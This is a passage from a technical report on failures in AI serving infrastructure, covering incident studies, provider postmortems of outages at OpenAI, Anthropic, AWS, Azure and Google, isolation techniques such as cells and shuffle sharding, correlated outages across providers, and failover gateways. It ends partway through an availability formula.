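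Failures of the inference engine caused 94 of the 156 high-severity incidents, or about 60%. Infrastructure caused 31 (20%), model configuration 25 (16%) and operational mistakes 6 (4%). Among the engine failures, about 40% were timeouts, 29% were exhausted resources and only 12% were crashes. A component stopped working entirely in roughly 23 of the 156 incidents, counting these crashes and the infrastructure incidents caused by bad machines or broken communication between machines. Such failures may be more common than this share suggests, because a failure that a spare absorbs never becomes a high-severity incident.

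Many of the other incidents need different remedies. In some timeouts, another part of the system reached its time limit while the engine was still working on a long request. A spare engine would not have helped, because the original one had not failed. Sending tokens to the user as the engine produces them keeps the connection active. After Microsoft introduced this and similar measures, one customer's timeout rate fell from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.47% in March.

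About 96% of the incidents (150 of 156) affected a single endpoint, the address through which customers reach a particular model deployment. Ranganathan and colleagues take this as a sign of effective containment. That is plausible, but the sample may be biased towards single-endpoint incidents. All 156 were rated 2 or 2.5 on Microsoft's severity scale, where 0 is the most critical. An outage across many endpoints would probably have received a more serious rating, and the study reports no incidents with such ratings. It also does not give the number of customers behind each endpoint.

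In 75 incidents, engineers took no action beyond monitoring, usually because the problem was temporary or corrected itself. They applied an urgent code or configuration fix in 44, added capacity in 15, restarted machines in 14, moved traffic in 7 and deleted a deployment in 1. In May, a quarter of incidents took more than about 49 hours to resolve. In most incidents, servers also returned a general error code. The researchers attribute this to monitoring gaps that let the system send requests to engines that could not answer them.

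An earlier Microsoft study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), covers serious incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. It attributes 27.2% to infrastructure, 24.5% to configuration, 21.5% to code bugs, 14.1% to customers' incorrect use and 12.7% to operators' errors. These figures are not directly comparable with the later figure of 60% for engine failures, because the earlier study has no engine category. An engine timeout would fall under infrastructure, configuration or code, depending on the cause. The earlier study also covers services for customizing models, which fail in other ways.

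In both studies, infrastructure accounts for a minority of serious incidents, and moving traffic to a healthy component rarely resolved an incident (2.7% of incidents in the earlier study and 4.5% in the later one). These figures again leave out successful automatic failovers.

Both studies come from Microsoft, so they show which problems got past the protections it had at the time. A provider with weaker failover would probably record more crashes. Neither study reports how many engines were running or how many requests they handled, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the figures. The figures are more useful as a list of causes for an operator to include in a fault tree.

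### Servers that answer wrongly

In 14.5% of the incidents that Chen and colleagues classified, the service returned an answer without an error, but the answer was bad or a content filter had malfunctioned. Faulty GPUs were one cause of strange output, sometimes producing gibberish. Such faults are hard for automatic monitors to recognize, and users often reported them first. Across all the generative AI incidents in the study, people detected 38.3%, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services.

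Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the best public account of such a case. It describes three overlapping bugs in the servers that run its Claude models. On 5 August 2025, the system began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and users received worse answers. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. The system also tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some people received poor answers repeatedly.

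The other two bugs arrived in late August and affected servers that use TPUs, Google's accelerators. One was a configuration error that occasionally made the model choose very unlikely tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The other was a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, and it was exposed by a change to the code that selects tokens. The system then used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and the fault sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. This happened only with certain batch sizes and settings, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method.

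All the affected servers would have passed simple health probes, and Anthropic's more demanding checks also missed the problem. Its engineers ran benchmarks and released changes to a small group of servers first, but the tests did not detect the damage because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen errors. Anthropic's public status record, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

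Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of accelerator. This variety limited the damage, since the corrupted characters came only from TPU servers and did not reach customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. But it also slowed the diagnosis, because the symptoms differed between platforms and seemed to have no common cause.

The recovery systems described earlier offer little protection against silent data corruption, because each acts only after something has detected a failure. Jayakody and colleagues include such corruption among the faults GhostServe addresses, but its recovery procedure starts from a GPU already known to have failed. If nobody notices that a GPU is producing wrong values, a backup of its cache will contain the same wrong values.

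Operators therefore have to examine the answers themselves to detect these faults. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better separate working from broken versions, and said it would run quality checks continuously on its live systems. When a fault affects 0.8% of requests, there is about a 45% chance that 100 test prompts sent through the normal route will all miss it, and a prompt that reaches a faulty server may still get an acceptable answer. Testing every server directly would catch a broken chip or compiler much sooner, but it would not catch a routing error like the one in August, because each server may work correctly for the requests it is meant to receive.

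## Shared login, routing and configuration systems

A provider's model servers all depend on the same few systems for login, routing, scheduling, configuration and looking up the network addresses of other programs. A fault in one of these systems can leave the provider unable to answer any requests, even when thousands of its model servers are still working.

Two faults in shared systems disrupted OpenAI's API on 4 December 2024. OpenAI's *API & ChatGPT Performance Degradation* (2024) reports that a wrong setting in the global load balancer made every API request fail for four minutes. The load balancer had a fallback pool of servers to use when the default pool failed, but the two pools were apparently not separate, since OpenAI's remedy was to make them distinct. Later that day, an upgrade cut the identity system off from its store of recent name lookups. Requests stalled for 30 seconds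 before the system fell back to a saved address, and 45% of API requests ended in errors that looked like customer cancellations.

### Login databases

On 21 November 2023, a large share of requests to OpenAI failed for about three and a half hours, including 75% of ChatGPT requests at the peak. (The company's write-up omits the year, which is taken from Android Authority's *ChatGPT back up after hours long outage* (2023), an article that quoted OpenAI's status message that day.) OpenAI attributed the failure to maintenance on a database used by the service that checks the identity of users and of OpenAI's own programs when they call one another. The database had two read replicas, and the maintenance disabled both at once.

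Engineers could not recover either replica, and their attempts to start new ones in other regions failed. Service returned only when the cloud supplier helped them start two replacements in the original region. The write-up also mentions a failure of the primary database but does not describe it. Most API requests for model-generated text succeeded during the outage, so the models were still running.

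OpenAI then suspended similar maintenance and added a switch that moves a chosen percentage of traffic away from the replicas. It also promised to review maintenance in advance and keep hot standbys ready during the work.

In July 2026, the loss of a single replica was enough to cause an outage. OpenAI (2026) describes how the fault spread on the morning of 19 July:

1. Cloud maintenance made one regional replica of a database behind an internal identity service unavailable.
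2. The remaining database capacity in the region could not carry the load, so queries slowed down or failed.
3. The failures made caches less effective, which put more load on other services.
4. Automatic failover moved too little traffic to other regions, and overload controls began to reject requests.
5. After 38 minutes, engineers began redirecting traffic by hand, and service was back to normal about 20 minutes later.

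The region had several replicas but needed all of them at that hour, so it had no spare. Six months earlier, Zhang had written that OpenAI keeps enough spare capacity in each region to cope with losing one replica of its main database. The identity service may use a different database without that spare capacity. OpenAI's planned fixes include checking explicitly that services can withstand the loss of a replica.

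Two days later, a supplier's unintended maintenance affected an identity database, and the supplier restarted the database twice. OpenAI (2026) reports that some new logins failed for 22 minutes and later for another 10, but people who had already signed in could keep using ChatGPT. Signed login tokens would explain the difference, since a gateway can verify a signature without querying the database.

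The damage from a login failure therefore depends on which requests need the database. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026) reports that routine maintenance on 11 March slowed its main application database for nearly three hours. Requests to Claude.ai failed or slowed down, and users could not sign in to Claude Code, its programming tool, but API traffic continued normally. Authentication errors on 28 April also affected the API, however, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026). On 13 November 2026, users again had trouble logging in to Claude.ai and Claude Code, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*, and Anthropic deployed a fix after a little over an hour.

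### OpenAI's control-plane outage of December 2024

On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or slowed badly for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) traces the outage to a change meant to improve reliability. Engineers installed a new telemetry service, which collects measurements, in all of the company's hundreds of Kubernetes clusters.

The new service made every machine send requests to its cluster's control plane, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. Since larger clusters also had more machines sending requests, the total load rose roughly with the square of the cluster's size. A cluster ten times as large as the test cluster would have had about a hundred times the load. The service caused no problems in the test cluster, but the control plane failed in most of the large clusters.

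Model servers that are already running can work without a control plane, but programs still need each other's network addresses. OpenAI's programs got these through name lookups that depended on the control plane. Each machine cached recent addresses, which hid the fault while the rollout continued. Over the next 20 minutes the cached addresses expired, and programs could no longer reach each other. They made many new lookups, which put even more load on the control plane.

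Engineers had identified the cause by 3:16 p.m., when customers were just beginning to notice. Removing the telemetry service required the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. The engineers simultaneously shrank the clusters, blocked access to the control plane's administrative interface and gave the control plane more servers, until they could remove the service. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38. Some clusters took longer because many programs were downloading the files they needed at once.

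Having hundreds of clusters gave little protection because the same change reached all of them within half an hour. Engineers moved traffic to healthy clusters where they could, but most of the large ones had failed together. OpenAI's *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT and API* (2024) describes a similar failure sixteen days earlier, when a global change to Kubernetes labels caused no trouble in small clusters and then overwhelmed the control planes of three of the largest GPU clusters.

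After the December outage, OpenAI promised to release infrastructure changes in phases and to monitor both the clusters and the services running on them. It also planned emergency access to the control plane and a way for programs to find each other without relying on it. Engineers would test these measures by releasing bad changes on purpose.

### The AWS name-lookup failure of October 2025

The cloud services that AI companies rent also rely on shared systems. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how redundant programs erased the northern Virginia network address of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

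A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan that lists which load balancers should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, run independently in three zones and apply these plans to the name records. On the night of 19 October, two of the Enactors interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
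2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to all the addresses.
3. The first Enactor's check was now out of date, and it overwrote the new plan for the main regional address with its old one.
4. The second Enactor then ran a routine clean-up that deletes very old plans. It deleted the plan that was now in force, which removed every entry for the regional address.
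5. With the active plan missing, no Enactor could apply another one, and engineers had to repair the records by hand.

The three Enactors protected the system against the loss of a zone, but they all changed the same records. Once those records were inconsistent, having healthy copies of the Enactor did not help. The conflict also required two Enactors working at the same time, so it would not have happened with only one.

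Engineers restored the records after about two and a half hours, but related disruption lasted another twelve. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a record called a lease for each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes. Renewals needed DynamoDB, so leases began to expire during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to re-establish so many leases that attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

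AWS calls this state congestive collapse. For example, if a system can complete 1,000 renewals a minute, each attempt expires after five minutes, and the queue stays above 5,000, then each new attempt expires before its turn. The system spends its time processing expired attempts. AWS had no established recovery procedure. Its engineers limited incoming work and restarted selected machines to empty the queues.

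Automatic failover then caused further problems. The load balancers' health-check system brought new virtual machines into service before their network settings arrived, so some health checks failed even though the equipment was working. The system repeatedly removed working capacity and restored it. The extra load this put on the health checks triggered failover between zones, which removed more capacity. Connection errors stopped after engineers turned off this failover. OpenAI (2026) reports a similar second wave of disruption on 23 July 2026, when a supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks dropped traffic during recovery from a network fault.

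AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the conflict between them. It also began work on limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks.

### Cells and shuffle sharding

These faults spread widely because many users and services depended on the same system. Engineers can limit the spread by dividing a service into cells, self-contained copies that each handle a share of the users. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) gives the example of a service with ten cells, where the failure of one cell leaves 90% of requests unaffected. A router sends each request to the right cell using a partition key, such as the customer's account number.

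Cells don't necessarily require more machines, since an operator with 30 hosts can divide them among the cells. Each cell has a fixed maximum size, so engineers can test one at full load, whereas OpenAI's test cluster in 2024 was too small to reveal the fault. All the cells still share the router, so AWS recommends making it as simple as possible.

Customers in the same cell can still harm each other. The GRIEF tests of inference engines found that combinations of valid requests can stop an engine. Suppose a service has eight workers (gateways or model replicas), and one customer's requests crash every worker that handles them. If all eight workers serve every customer, failover can send those requests to one worker after another until all eight have crashed. If the workers are split into four fixed pairs, each serving a quarter of the customers, the requests crash one pair and only that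 quarter loses service.

AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes reducing this share by giving customers different, overlapping combinations of workers. Eight workers form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. If the operator assigns pairs at random, a second customer has a 1 in 28 chance of getting the same pair as the first. Of the other 27 pairs, 12 have one worker in common with the first customer's pair and 15 have none.

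| Arrangement of eight workers | Customers who lose all their workers | Customers who lose one of two | Customers who lose none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers serve everyone | Up to 100% | – | – |
| Four fixed pairs | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| 28 overlapping pairs | 3.6% | 42.9% | 53.6% |

Customers who lose one worker keep their service only if their software retries on the other. The remaining workers also need spare capacity. If every pair carries equal traffic, six workers have to serve 27 pairs, which is 29% more traffic per worker than before, so workers must normally run below about 78% of capacity. The protection weakens if several customers disable workers at once. Two customers who disable four workers between them cut off 6 of the 28 pairs, or 21%.

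Shuffle sharding separates customers much better in larger fleets. Route 53, the AWS name service, assigns each customer's domain to four of 2,048 virtual name servers, which gives about 730 billion combinations. No two domains share more than two servers. Brooker (2026) combines shuffle sharding with two other methods to limit how much one customer's heavy traffic slows down others. The system puts each request in the shortest queue available to that customer, and it changes the assignments periodically so that nobody gets bad service for long. Shuffle sharding does not help when everyone needs the same record, as in the DynamoDB failure.

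### Static stability

AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* describes how to keep a service running when its control plane fails. In a statically stable design, the data plane keeps a local copy of its last good configuration and continues to work from it. Each physical server in EC2, for example, stores the information it needs to direct network traffic. When the October 2025 outage tested this design, customers could not start new virtual machines for hours, but those already running stayed healthy.

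OpenAI's name caches gave similar protection in December 2024, but only until the saved answers expired. On 4 December, the identity system could use a saved address for longer, but it waited 30 seconds before doing so. A saved configuration is most useful if it lasts as long as the outage and programs switch to it quickly. However, programs receive no updates in the meantime, including an instruction to stop accepting a stolen key. Static stability also does not help if the control plane distributes a wrong configuration, so programs need to check new settings before they discard the old ones.

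The design requires spare capacity that is already running, because starting replacements during an outage depends on the control plane. In an example from AWS's *Zonal services*, a service needs six virtual machines and runs nine, three in each of three zones. It can lose a zone without starting anything new, but it runs 50% more machines than it needs. With n zones, the extra capacity is 1/(n − 1) of what the service needs, or 100% for two zones and about 33% for four. If each machine in the example were a model replica on eight GPUs, the three extra machines would use 24 GPUs.

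Keeping requests within one zone also helps with faults that health checks miss. Suppose one of three zones is faulty and a request passes through five services, each of which sends it to a zone at random. The request has a (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, chance of avoiding the faulty zone. If it stays in the zone where it started, the chance is 67%.

### Staged changes and separate maintenance

Updating a fleet in steps, known as staged rollout, limits the damage from a bad change. AWS starts with one machine and moves on to larger groups. For EC2, it updates different zones in a region on different days.

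OpenAI's outages show that the wait between stages of such a process must be longer than the time a fault takes to appear. In December 2024, engineers updated every cluster in 29 minutes, while caches hid the damage for up to 20 minutes. The early stages must also include a large cluster, because success in small clusters in November had been weak evidence that a change was safe.

The rollout system can also fail. On 25 July 2026, a configuration update at OpenAI changed routing in a way that was incompatible with the running version of an internal service. OpenAI (2026) reports that the service could no longer retrieve user data, which disrupted logins and other functions across ChatGPT, the API and Codex, its coding tool. Engineers reversed the update after about 50 minutes, but a bug kept the system from properly blocking it, and an automated deployment applied it again an hour and a half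 later. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted this as the company's fourth incident in four days, on a platform with 900 million weekly users. OpenAI has since fixed the bug, and its other measures include checking that new configurations are compatible with the service versions that must support them.

Maintenance needs the same separation as software changes. If the two login replicas had been in separate maintenance windows in 2023, one could have stayed in service while the operator checked the other. But cloud suppliers carry out much of this work, so an AI provider can't enforce the schedule alone. After the unintended maintenance of 21 July 2026, OpenAI began arranging verified maintenance exclusions with its supplier and extra checks before disruptive work.

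Slow rollouts also carry a security risk, because attackers can use a known flaw until the fix reaches every machine. AI has increased the pressure to patch quickly by finding thousands of software vulnerabilities within a few months. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that the US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked a wave of outages in November to companies patching on a much larger scale. The public evidence for that link is limited. Microsoft attributed its outage to two network software bugs, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months, and the US aviation regulator's outage involved a router. Still, an operator that shortens its rollouts to patch faster has less time to notice a bad patch.

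### Limits on retries

When a request fails, the program that sent it often tries again. This helps with brief faults but adds load to a system that is already overloaded. If a request passes through three programs and each makes up to three attempts, one click by a user can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database queries. Zhang describes several serious incidents at OpenAI in which a sudden increase in load slowed the database, requests timed out, and retries made the overload worse.

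OpenAI therefore limits the rate of requests at several levels, from the application to individual types of query, and avoids very short intervals between retries. When many requests need an item that is missing from the cache, only one fetches it from the database, and the others wait for the result. After the outage of 19 July 2026, OpenAI said it was also strengthening its circuit breakers, which temporarily stop sending requests to a failing service so that it can recover.

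A request limit has to be strict enough to protect the database without rejecting traffic that the service could have handled. At AWS, request limits helped EC2 recover, but customers kept receiving errors until engineers relaxed the limits. AWS now plans to base the limit in its network-settings system on the length of the queue, so that it becomes stricter only when work builds up.

### What isolation costs

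The most visible drawback of isolation is the need for spare capacity. Small cells increase that need, because a busy cell can't simply use a free worker in another cell. Operators also have more separate systems to configure, monitor and update. AWS acknowledges that running network equipment separately in each zone creates this extra work, both for itself and for customers, who have to set up connections for each zone. Engineers are more likely to make a mistake when there are more settings, so the extra work is easiest to justify for the systems that everything else depends on.

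Zhang estimates that splitting OpenAI's main database would require changes to hundreds of application endpoints and could take months or years. The company instead sends new workloads to databases that are already divided, and moves existing workloads to them when it can. OpenAI can add only so many replicas to the main database, because the primary has to send every change to each of them. It is testing a setup in which some replicas pass changes on to others, but this makes failover more complicated.

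Some information has to stay consistent across the whole service. Two different people must not be able to register the same username in separate cells, and a cell cannot enforce a customer's total spending limit without a record of what the customer has spent in other cells. Operators can keep these records small and store copies in each cell, but the copies still need updates from a shared source.

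Engineers may also create a shared dependency by accident. During the October 2025 outage, some customers of Redshift, an AWS database for analysing large amounts of data, could not run queries with their usual AWS credentials in any region. AWS traced the problem to a defect in Redshift, which looked up users' groups through a service in northern Virginia regardless of where the customer's database was.

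## Data centres, cloud suppliers and switching between AI providers

Two systems with separate software may still share a building, a power feed or a cooling plant. AI providers rent much of this equipment from cloud suppliers, which sell it under location labels such as "zone" and "region". Customers rely on these labels to decide where to put replicas. The labels describe how the supplier intends to separate its equipment, but several outages in 2026 crossed those boundaries.

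### From the power feed to the region

A data centre takes electricity from the public grid through one or more feeds. If the grid fails, batteries keep the machines running for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Almost all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, so the building needs a cooling system, which also needs power. Without cooling, servers have to shut down to avoid damage, even if they still have power.

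A zone is one or more data centres that normally have their own power, cooling and network connections. A region typically contains three zones. They are close enough together that databases can copy every change between them with little delay, but one storm can also reach all three.

The zones of a region also share software. On 24 April 2026, a fault in the networking control plane of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, began in one zone of the East US region and later appeared in the other two. Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) attributes the fault partly to a flaw in a recent update. Neither automatic nor manual failover worked, and for almost 12 hours customers had trouble creating or changing resources.

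According to the same page, a zone number may correspond to different physical zones in different subscriptions. A company that puts one replica in zone 1 under its first subscription and another in zone 2 under its second could therefore end up with both in the same physical zone.

Regions are much further apart, but a whole region can fail too. On 23 July 2026, a supplier's maintenance system applied routine network work to more devices than intended and removed routes that carried traffic into and out of one region. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT, the API and Codex had errors for about three and a half hours before a second wave of disruption began. It now plans to run more of its critical services in several regions.

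One cause can also disable two regions. Financial Express (2026), citing Control Plane's outage tracker, reports that drone strikes damaged AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. The tracker still listed both incidents as open in November, and some data stored only in those regions could not be recovered.

### The cooling failure in West US 2

On 29 May 2026, lightning cut grid power to several data centres in Azure's West US 2 region. Control Plane's tracker lists two affected zones, but Microsoft Azure's preliminary review lists three, with shutdowns in at least one data centre in each. The lower count may date from late in the recovery, since Pingoru's (2026) copy of Microsoft's live updates shows zone 2 working again while engineers were still restoring storage in zones 1 and 3.

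The backup generators started correctly in all three zones, but parts of the cooling system faulted and locked themselves to protect the equipment. Temperatures rose, and servers began shutting down automatically 16 minutes after customers first noticed problems. Microsoft Azure calls this a systemic failure across several zones, despite a design that generally isolates them. That suggests a common weakness in the cooling equipment or its protection logic, although the preliminary review does not identify one. Microsoft is examining why the system locked completely when it could have kept running at reduced power.

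Engineers restored cooling in about an hour and a half, but the last services recovered 22 hours after the outage began. Storage systems caused most of the delay, because staff had to check the data on them for damage, in sequence, before reconnecting them. An AI provider in such a region could be unable to restart its engines until the storage returned, even if its GPUs worked.

A very small fault can cause a long outage. In July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop at a Dutch data centre triggered a protective circuit breaker, and the resulting cooling failure interrupted three specialised services for almost 15 hours, according to Google Cloud (2026). Five of the eight 2026 cloud outages that Financial Express details from the tracker began with power or cooling problems.

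### The power failure in London

Google's London region lost one of its three zones on 20 October 2026. The data centre had a 2N power design, with two complete feeds, A and B, and a bank of generators behind them. Google Cloud (2026) explains how one damaged cable defeated all of this:

1. A generator test on 14 October revealed problems, and engineers opened the circuit breaker on feed B so that they could make repairs. Feed A then carried the whole load.
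2. At 6:53 a.m. on 20 October, an underground cable fault outside the site cut feed A.
3. The controller that should have started the generators checked for voltage on feed B's cable, upstream of the open breaker. The cable was live, so the controller concluded that the building had power.
4. A standby controller ran the same logic and read the same sensors, so it made the same mistake.
5. Staff tried to move the load remotely, but the controller blocked them for the same reason. The batteries ran out, and the zone went down at 7:00.

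In the notation of a fault tree, where G stands for a failure of the generators to start, the design was meant to give:

Power lost = A AND B AND G

The repairs had already made B true, and the controller's error made G true whenever feed B had a live cable and an open breaker. That left {A} as a minimal cut set, meaning that A alone was enough to cause the failure. A diagram of the building would still have shown two feeds, two controllers and a bank of generators. Staff had to switch to a third grid connection by hand, and power did not return through it until 7:54.

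The zone's failure should not have affected services spread over the whole region, but many had errors. Work moved to the other two zones faster than they could absorb it, and some failovers failed for lack of capacity. Some control systems in the healthy zones also kept calling components in the failed zone and waiting for replies. In AlloyDB, a Google database, automatic failover started up to 95 minutes late because the notification that triggers it was delayed.

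Apigee X, Google's product for running API gateways, keeps three copies of its data and needs two of them to agree. Each copy should be in a different zone, but a scheduling error had put two in the zone that lost power. Apigee X returned errors for more than seven hours. Google has since checked its other Apigee installations and added an alert for copies that end up in the same zone.

Google found no impact on its own services outside the London region, but some of its customers served people elsewhere. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the failure disrupted Lloyds' banking app, video systems in UK courts, and card payments and transfers across Europe at the finance company Revolut.

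### The outages of 3 September 2026

Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once, as Walker noted that day in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026). The table gives Pacific times. The times for Claude and ChatGPT come mainly from copies of the companies' notices in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). The times for Grok come from Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

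| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:26 | Anthropic says it is investigating errors in three Claude models |
| About 6:30 | Grok fails |
| 6:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
| 6:50 | Anthropic extends its list to seven models |
| About 7:27 | Users begin to report problems with ChatGPT |
| 7:43 | OpenAI posts its first notice |
| 8:17 | OpenAI applies a fix |
| 8:25 | Only Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 still have errors |
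| 9:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 9:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| 10:05 | Grok's operator reports a fix |

Each company gave a different explanation. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to unnamed "compute partners". Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue. OpenAI cited a routing error that began at about 7:43.

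The Memphis outage is a plausible cause of Claude's problems. Anthropic rents all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis under a deal that ITPro reported in May, and Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other. However, Anthropic did not confirm a connection when it reported its outage, and it also uses equipment from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, possibly because Anthropic moved work away from Memphis or because its fault was somewhere else.

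There is less evidence that all three outages had the same cause. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime that day, and Cloudflare, a large network-edge supplier, told ITPro that its services were working normally. Some coverage blamed Azure's East US region, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found no such incident in Azure's status history. The day after the outages, Xinhua reported that public information had not confirmed a common cause.

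Some users on the social network X suggested that people who could not reach Claude or Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed about an hour after the others. But people trying to open ChatGPT reported error 404, which means that a server cannot find the requested page. This error is more typical of bad routing than of overload.

The complaint numbers also make the theory less likely. According to Notebookcheck, US reports on Downdetector, a site that collects user complaints, peaked at about 1,400 for Claude, 1,200 for Grok and more than 35,000 for ChatGPT. If complaints are even roughly proportional to users, those displaced from Claude and Grok would have added little to ChatGPT's traffic. The theory is still possible, because routing errors and overload can occur together. On 14 July, a routing change at OpenAI sent too much traffic to a small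 part of its capacity and overloaded it for 40 minutes.

### How often AI services fail, and how often together

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) provides longer-term evidence on whether providers fail together. The researchers wrote a program that collected every outage and incident published on the status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI up to 31 August 2024. The data cover eight services and 542 incident reports, the earliest from February 2021. The researchers measured the time from a company's first notice to its announcement that the problem was resolved, and the time between the starts of consecutive incidents.

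| Service | Median time between incidents | Median time to resolve | Average availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.0 days | 1.3 hours | 99.66% |
| Claude | 1.7 days | 0.9 hours | 99.84% |
| OpenAI API | 2.0 days | 1.2 hours | 99.82% |
| Anthropic API | 2.1 days | 0.8 hours | 99.92% |

The availability figures follow a common status-page convention that counts each minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes. ChatGPT had 5,185 minutes of outage in the period, which this weighting reduces to 2,744. Counting every minute in full would lower its availability to about 99.36%.

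Services from the same provider often failed on the same day. Claude had an outage on 24 of the 25 days when Anthropic's API did, and about 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services. OpenAI separated its services better, and only about 8% of its incidents affected all four. Even so, its API had an outage on nearly half of the days when ChatGPT did.

Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different providers and suggest that users could keep one provider as a backup for another. Their data support this better for some pairs than for others. OpenAI's API had an outage on only one of the 25 days when Anthropic's API did, which is no more than chance would produce. But ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of Claude's 29 outage days, or 24%, compared with about 11% of all days. If the two services' outages were independent and ChatGPT's rate was steady, the chance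 of seven or more shared days would be about 4%.

Outages on the same day may have causes other than a shared supplier. The researchers also found that both companies had more incidents on weekdays and during US working hours, when demand is higher and engineers probably make more changes. Two outages on the same day may also be hours apart. Claude and Character.AI had no outage days in common, even though both used Google Cloud.

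More recent figures suggest disruption has become more frequent. Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, analysed 3.72 million US user reports about four AI services and two cloud suppliers from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. It defined a major disruption day as one with more than ten times a service's normal number of reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that the AI services had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the same quarter of 2026.

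Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, Gemini for 7, Microsoft Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2, so most of the increase probably reflects one provider's difficulties. The threshold also depends on how many reports each service usually receives. For a service that usually receives 20 a day, 201 count as a major disruption, while one that usually receives 2,000 needs more than 20,000. If Ookla used one baseline for the whole period, user growth would also have raised the later count.

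User reports can appear before a provider's own notice. On 3 September, complaints about ChatGPT began 16 minutes before OpenAI's first notice. But users can only describe what they see, and some blame the wrong service. Downdetector received roughly 500 reports about Gemini that day, although Google posted no outage notice for it.

Status pages show what each company chooses to publish. Only about 6% of the incident reports that Chu and colleagues studied included a later explanation of the cause. Severity labels are also hard to compare. IsDown lists Anthropic's incident of 3 September as major and OpenAI's as minor, though ChatGPT had about 25 times as many complaints at its peak.

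A customer who assumes that outages at two AI providers are independent can badly underestimate how long both will be down together. In early September, according to Notebookcheck, OpenAI reported 99.64% availability for ChatGPT over the previous 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for Claude's website. If the outages were independent, both services would be down together for 0.0036 × 0.006 of the time, or less than three minutes in 90 days. On the morning of 3 September, their problems overlapped for at least 34 minutes. Neither service failed for everyone, and β can't be estimated from a day chosen because it was unusual.

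### Switching to another provider

A company that wants to use several AI providers usually places its own gateway between its applications and the providers' APIs. The gateway forwards each request to the preferred provider and switches to another if that provider fails.

The gateway must first detect the failure. Status pages are too slow, so it should measure errors and delays in the company's own traffic and send occasional test prompts. It should also track each model separately. At 8:25 on 3 September, most Claude models were working again but two were not, so customers using those two could have switched to another Claude model without changing provider.

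Next, the gateway has to translate the request, because providers use different formats for instructions, images and descriptions of the tools a model may use. The new provider also has no record of the conversation, so the gateway must send it in full. Files stored with the first provider are unavailable unless the customer kept copies.

The second provider must also accept enough traffic. Providers limit how many requests and tokens each customer may send per minute, and a rarely used account may have a low limit. If a company normally processes two million tokens a minute and its backup account allows 200,000, nine-tenths of its work will stop when it switches, even if the backup provider is working normally.

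Differences between the models are harder to deal with. A prompt refined on one model may produce a different format, a refusal or a worse answer on another. The company therefore has to test its prompts on both models and repeat the tests whenever either provider updates its model. Agents need more care, because they may already have acted when the provider fails. If an agent has sent a payment but not yet recorded it, a second model that takes over may send it again. Each action needs a unique number so that the system receiving it can recognise a repeat.

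The company can avoid some of these problems by buying the same model through two suppliers, as Anthropic's customers can through Amazon's and Google's clouds. The prompts then need little or no change. But a fault in the model, or a decision by its developer to withdraw it, would affect both suppliers.

### The gateway as a new single point of failure

Every request now depends on the gateway, so the gateway is in series with the pair of providers. If G is its availability and P₁ and P₂ are those of the providers, the availability of the whole arrangement is:

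A = G × (1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂))

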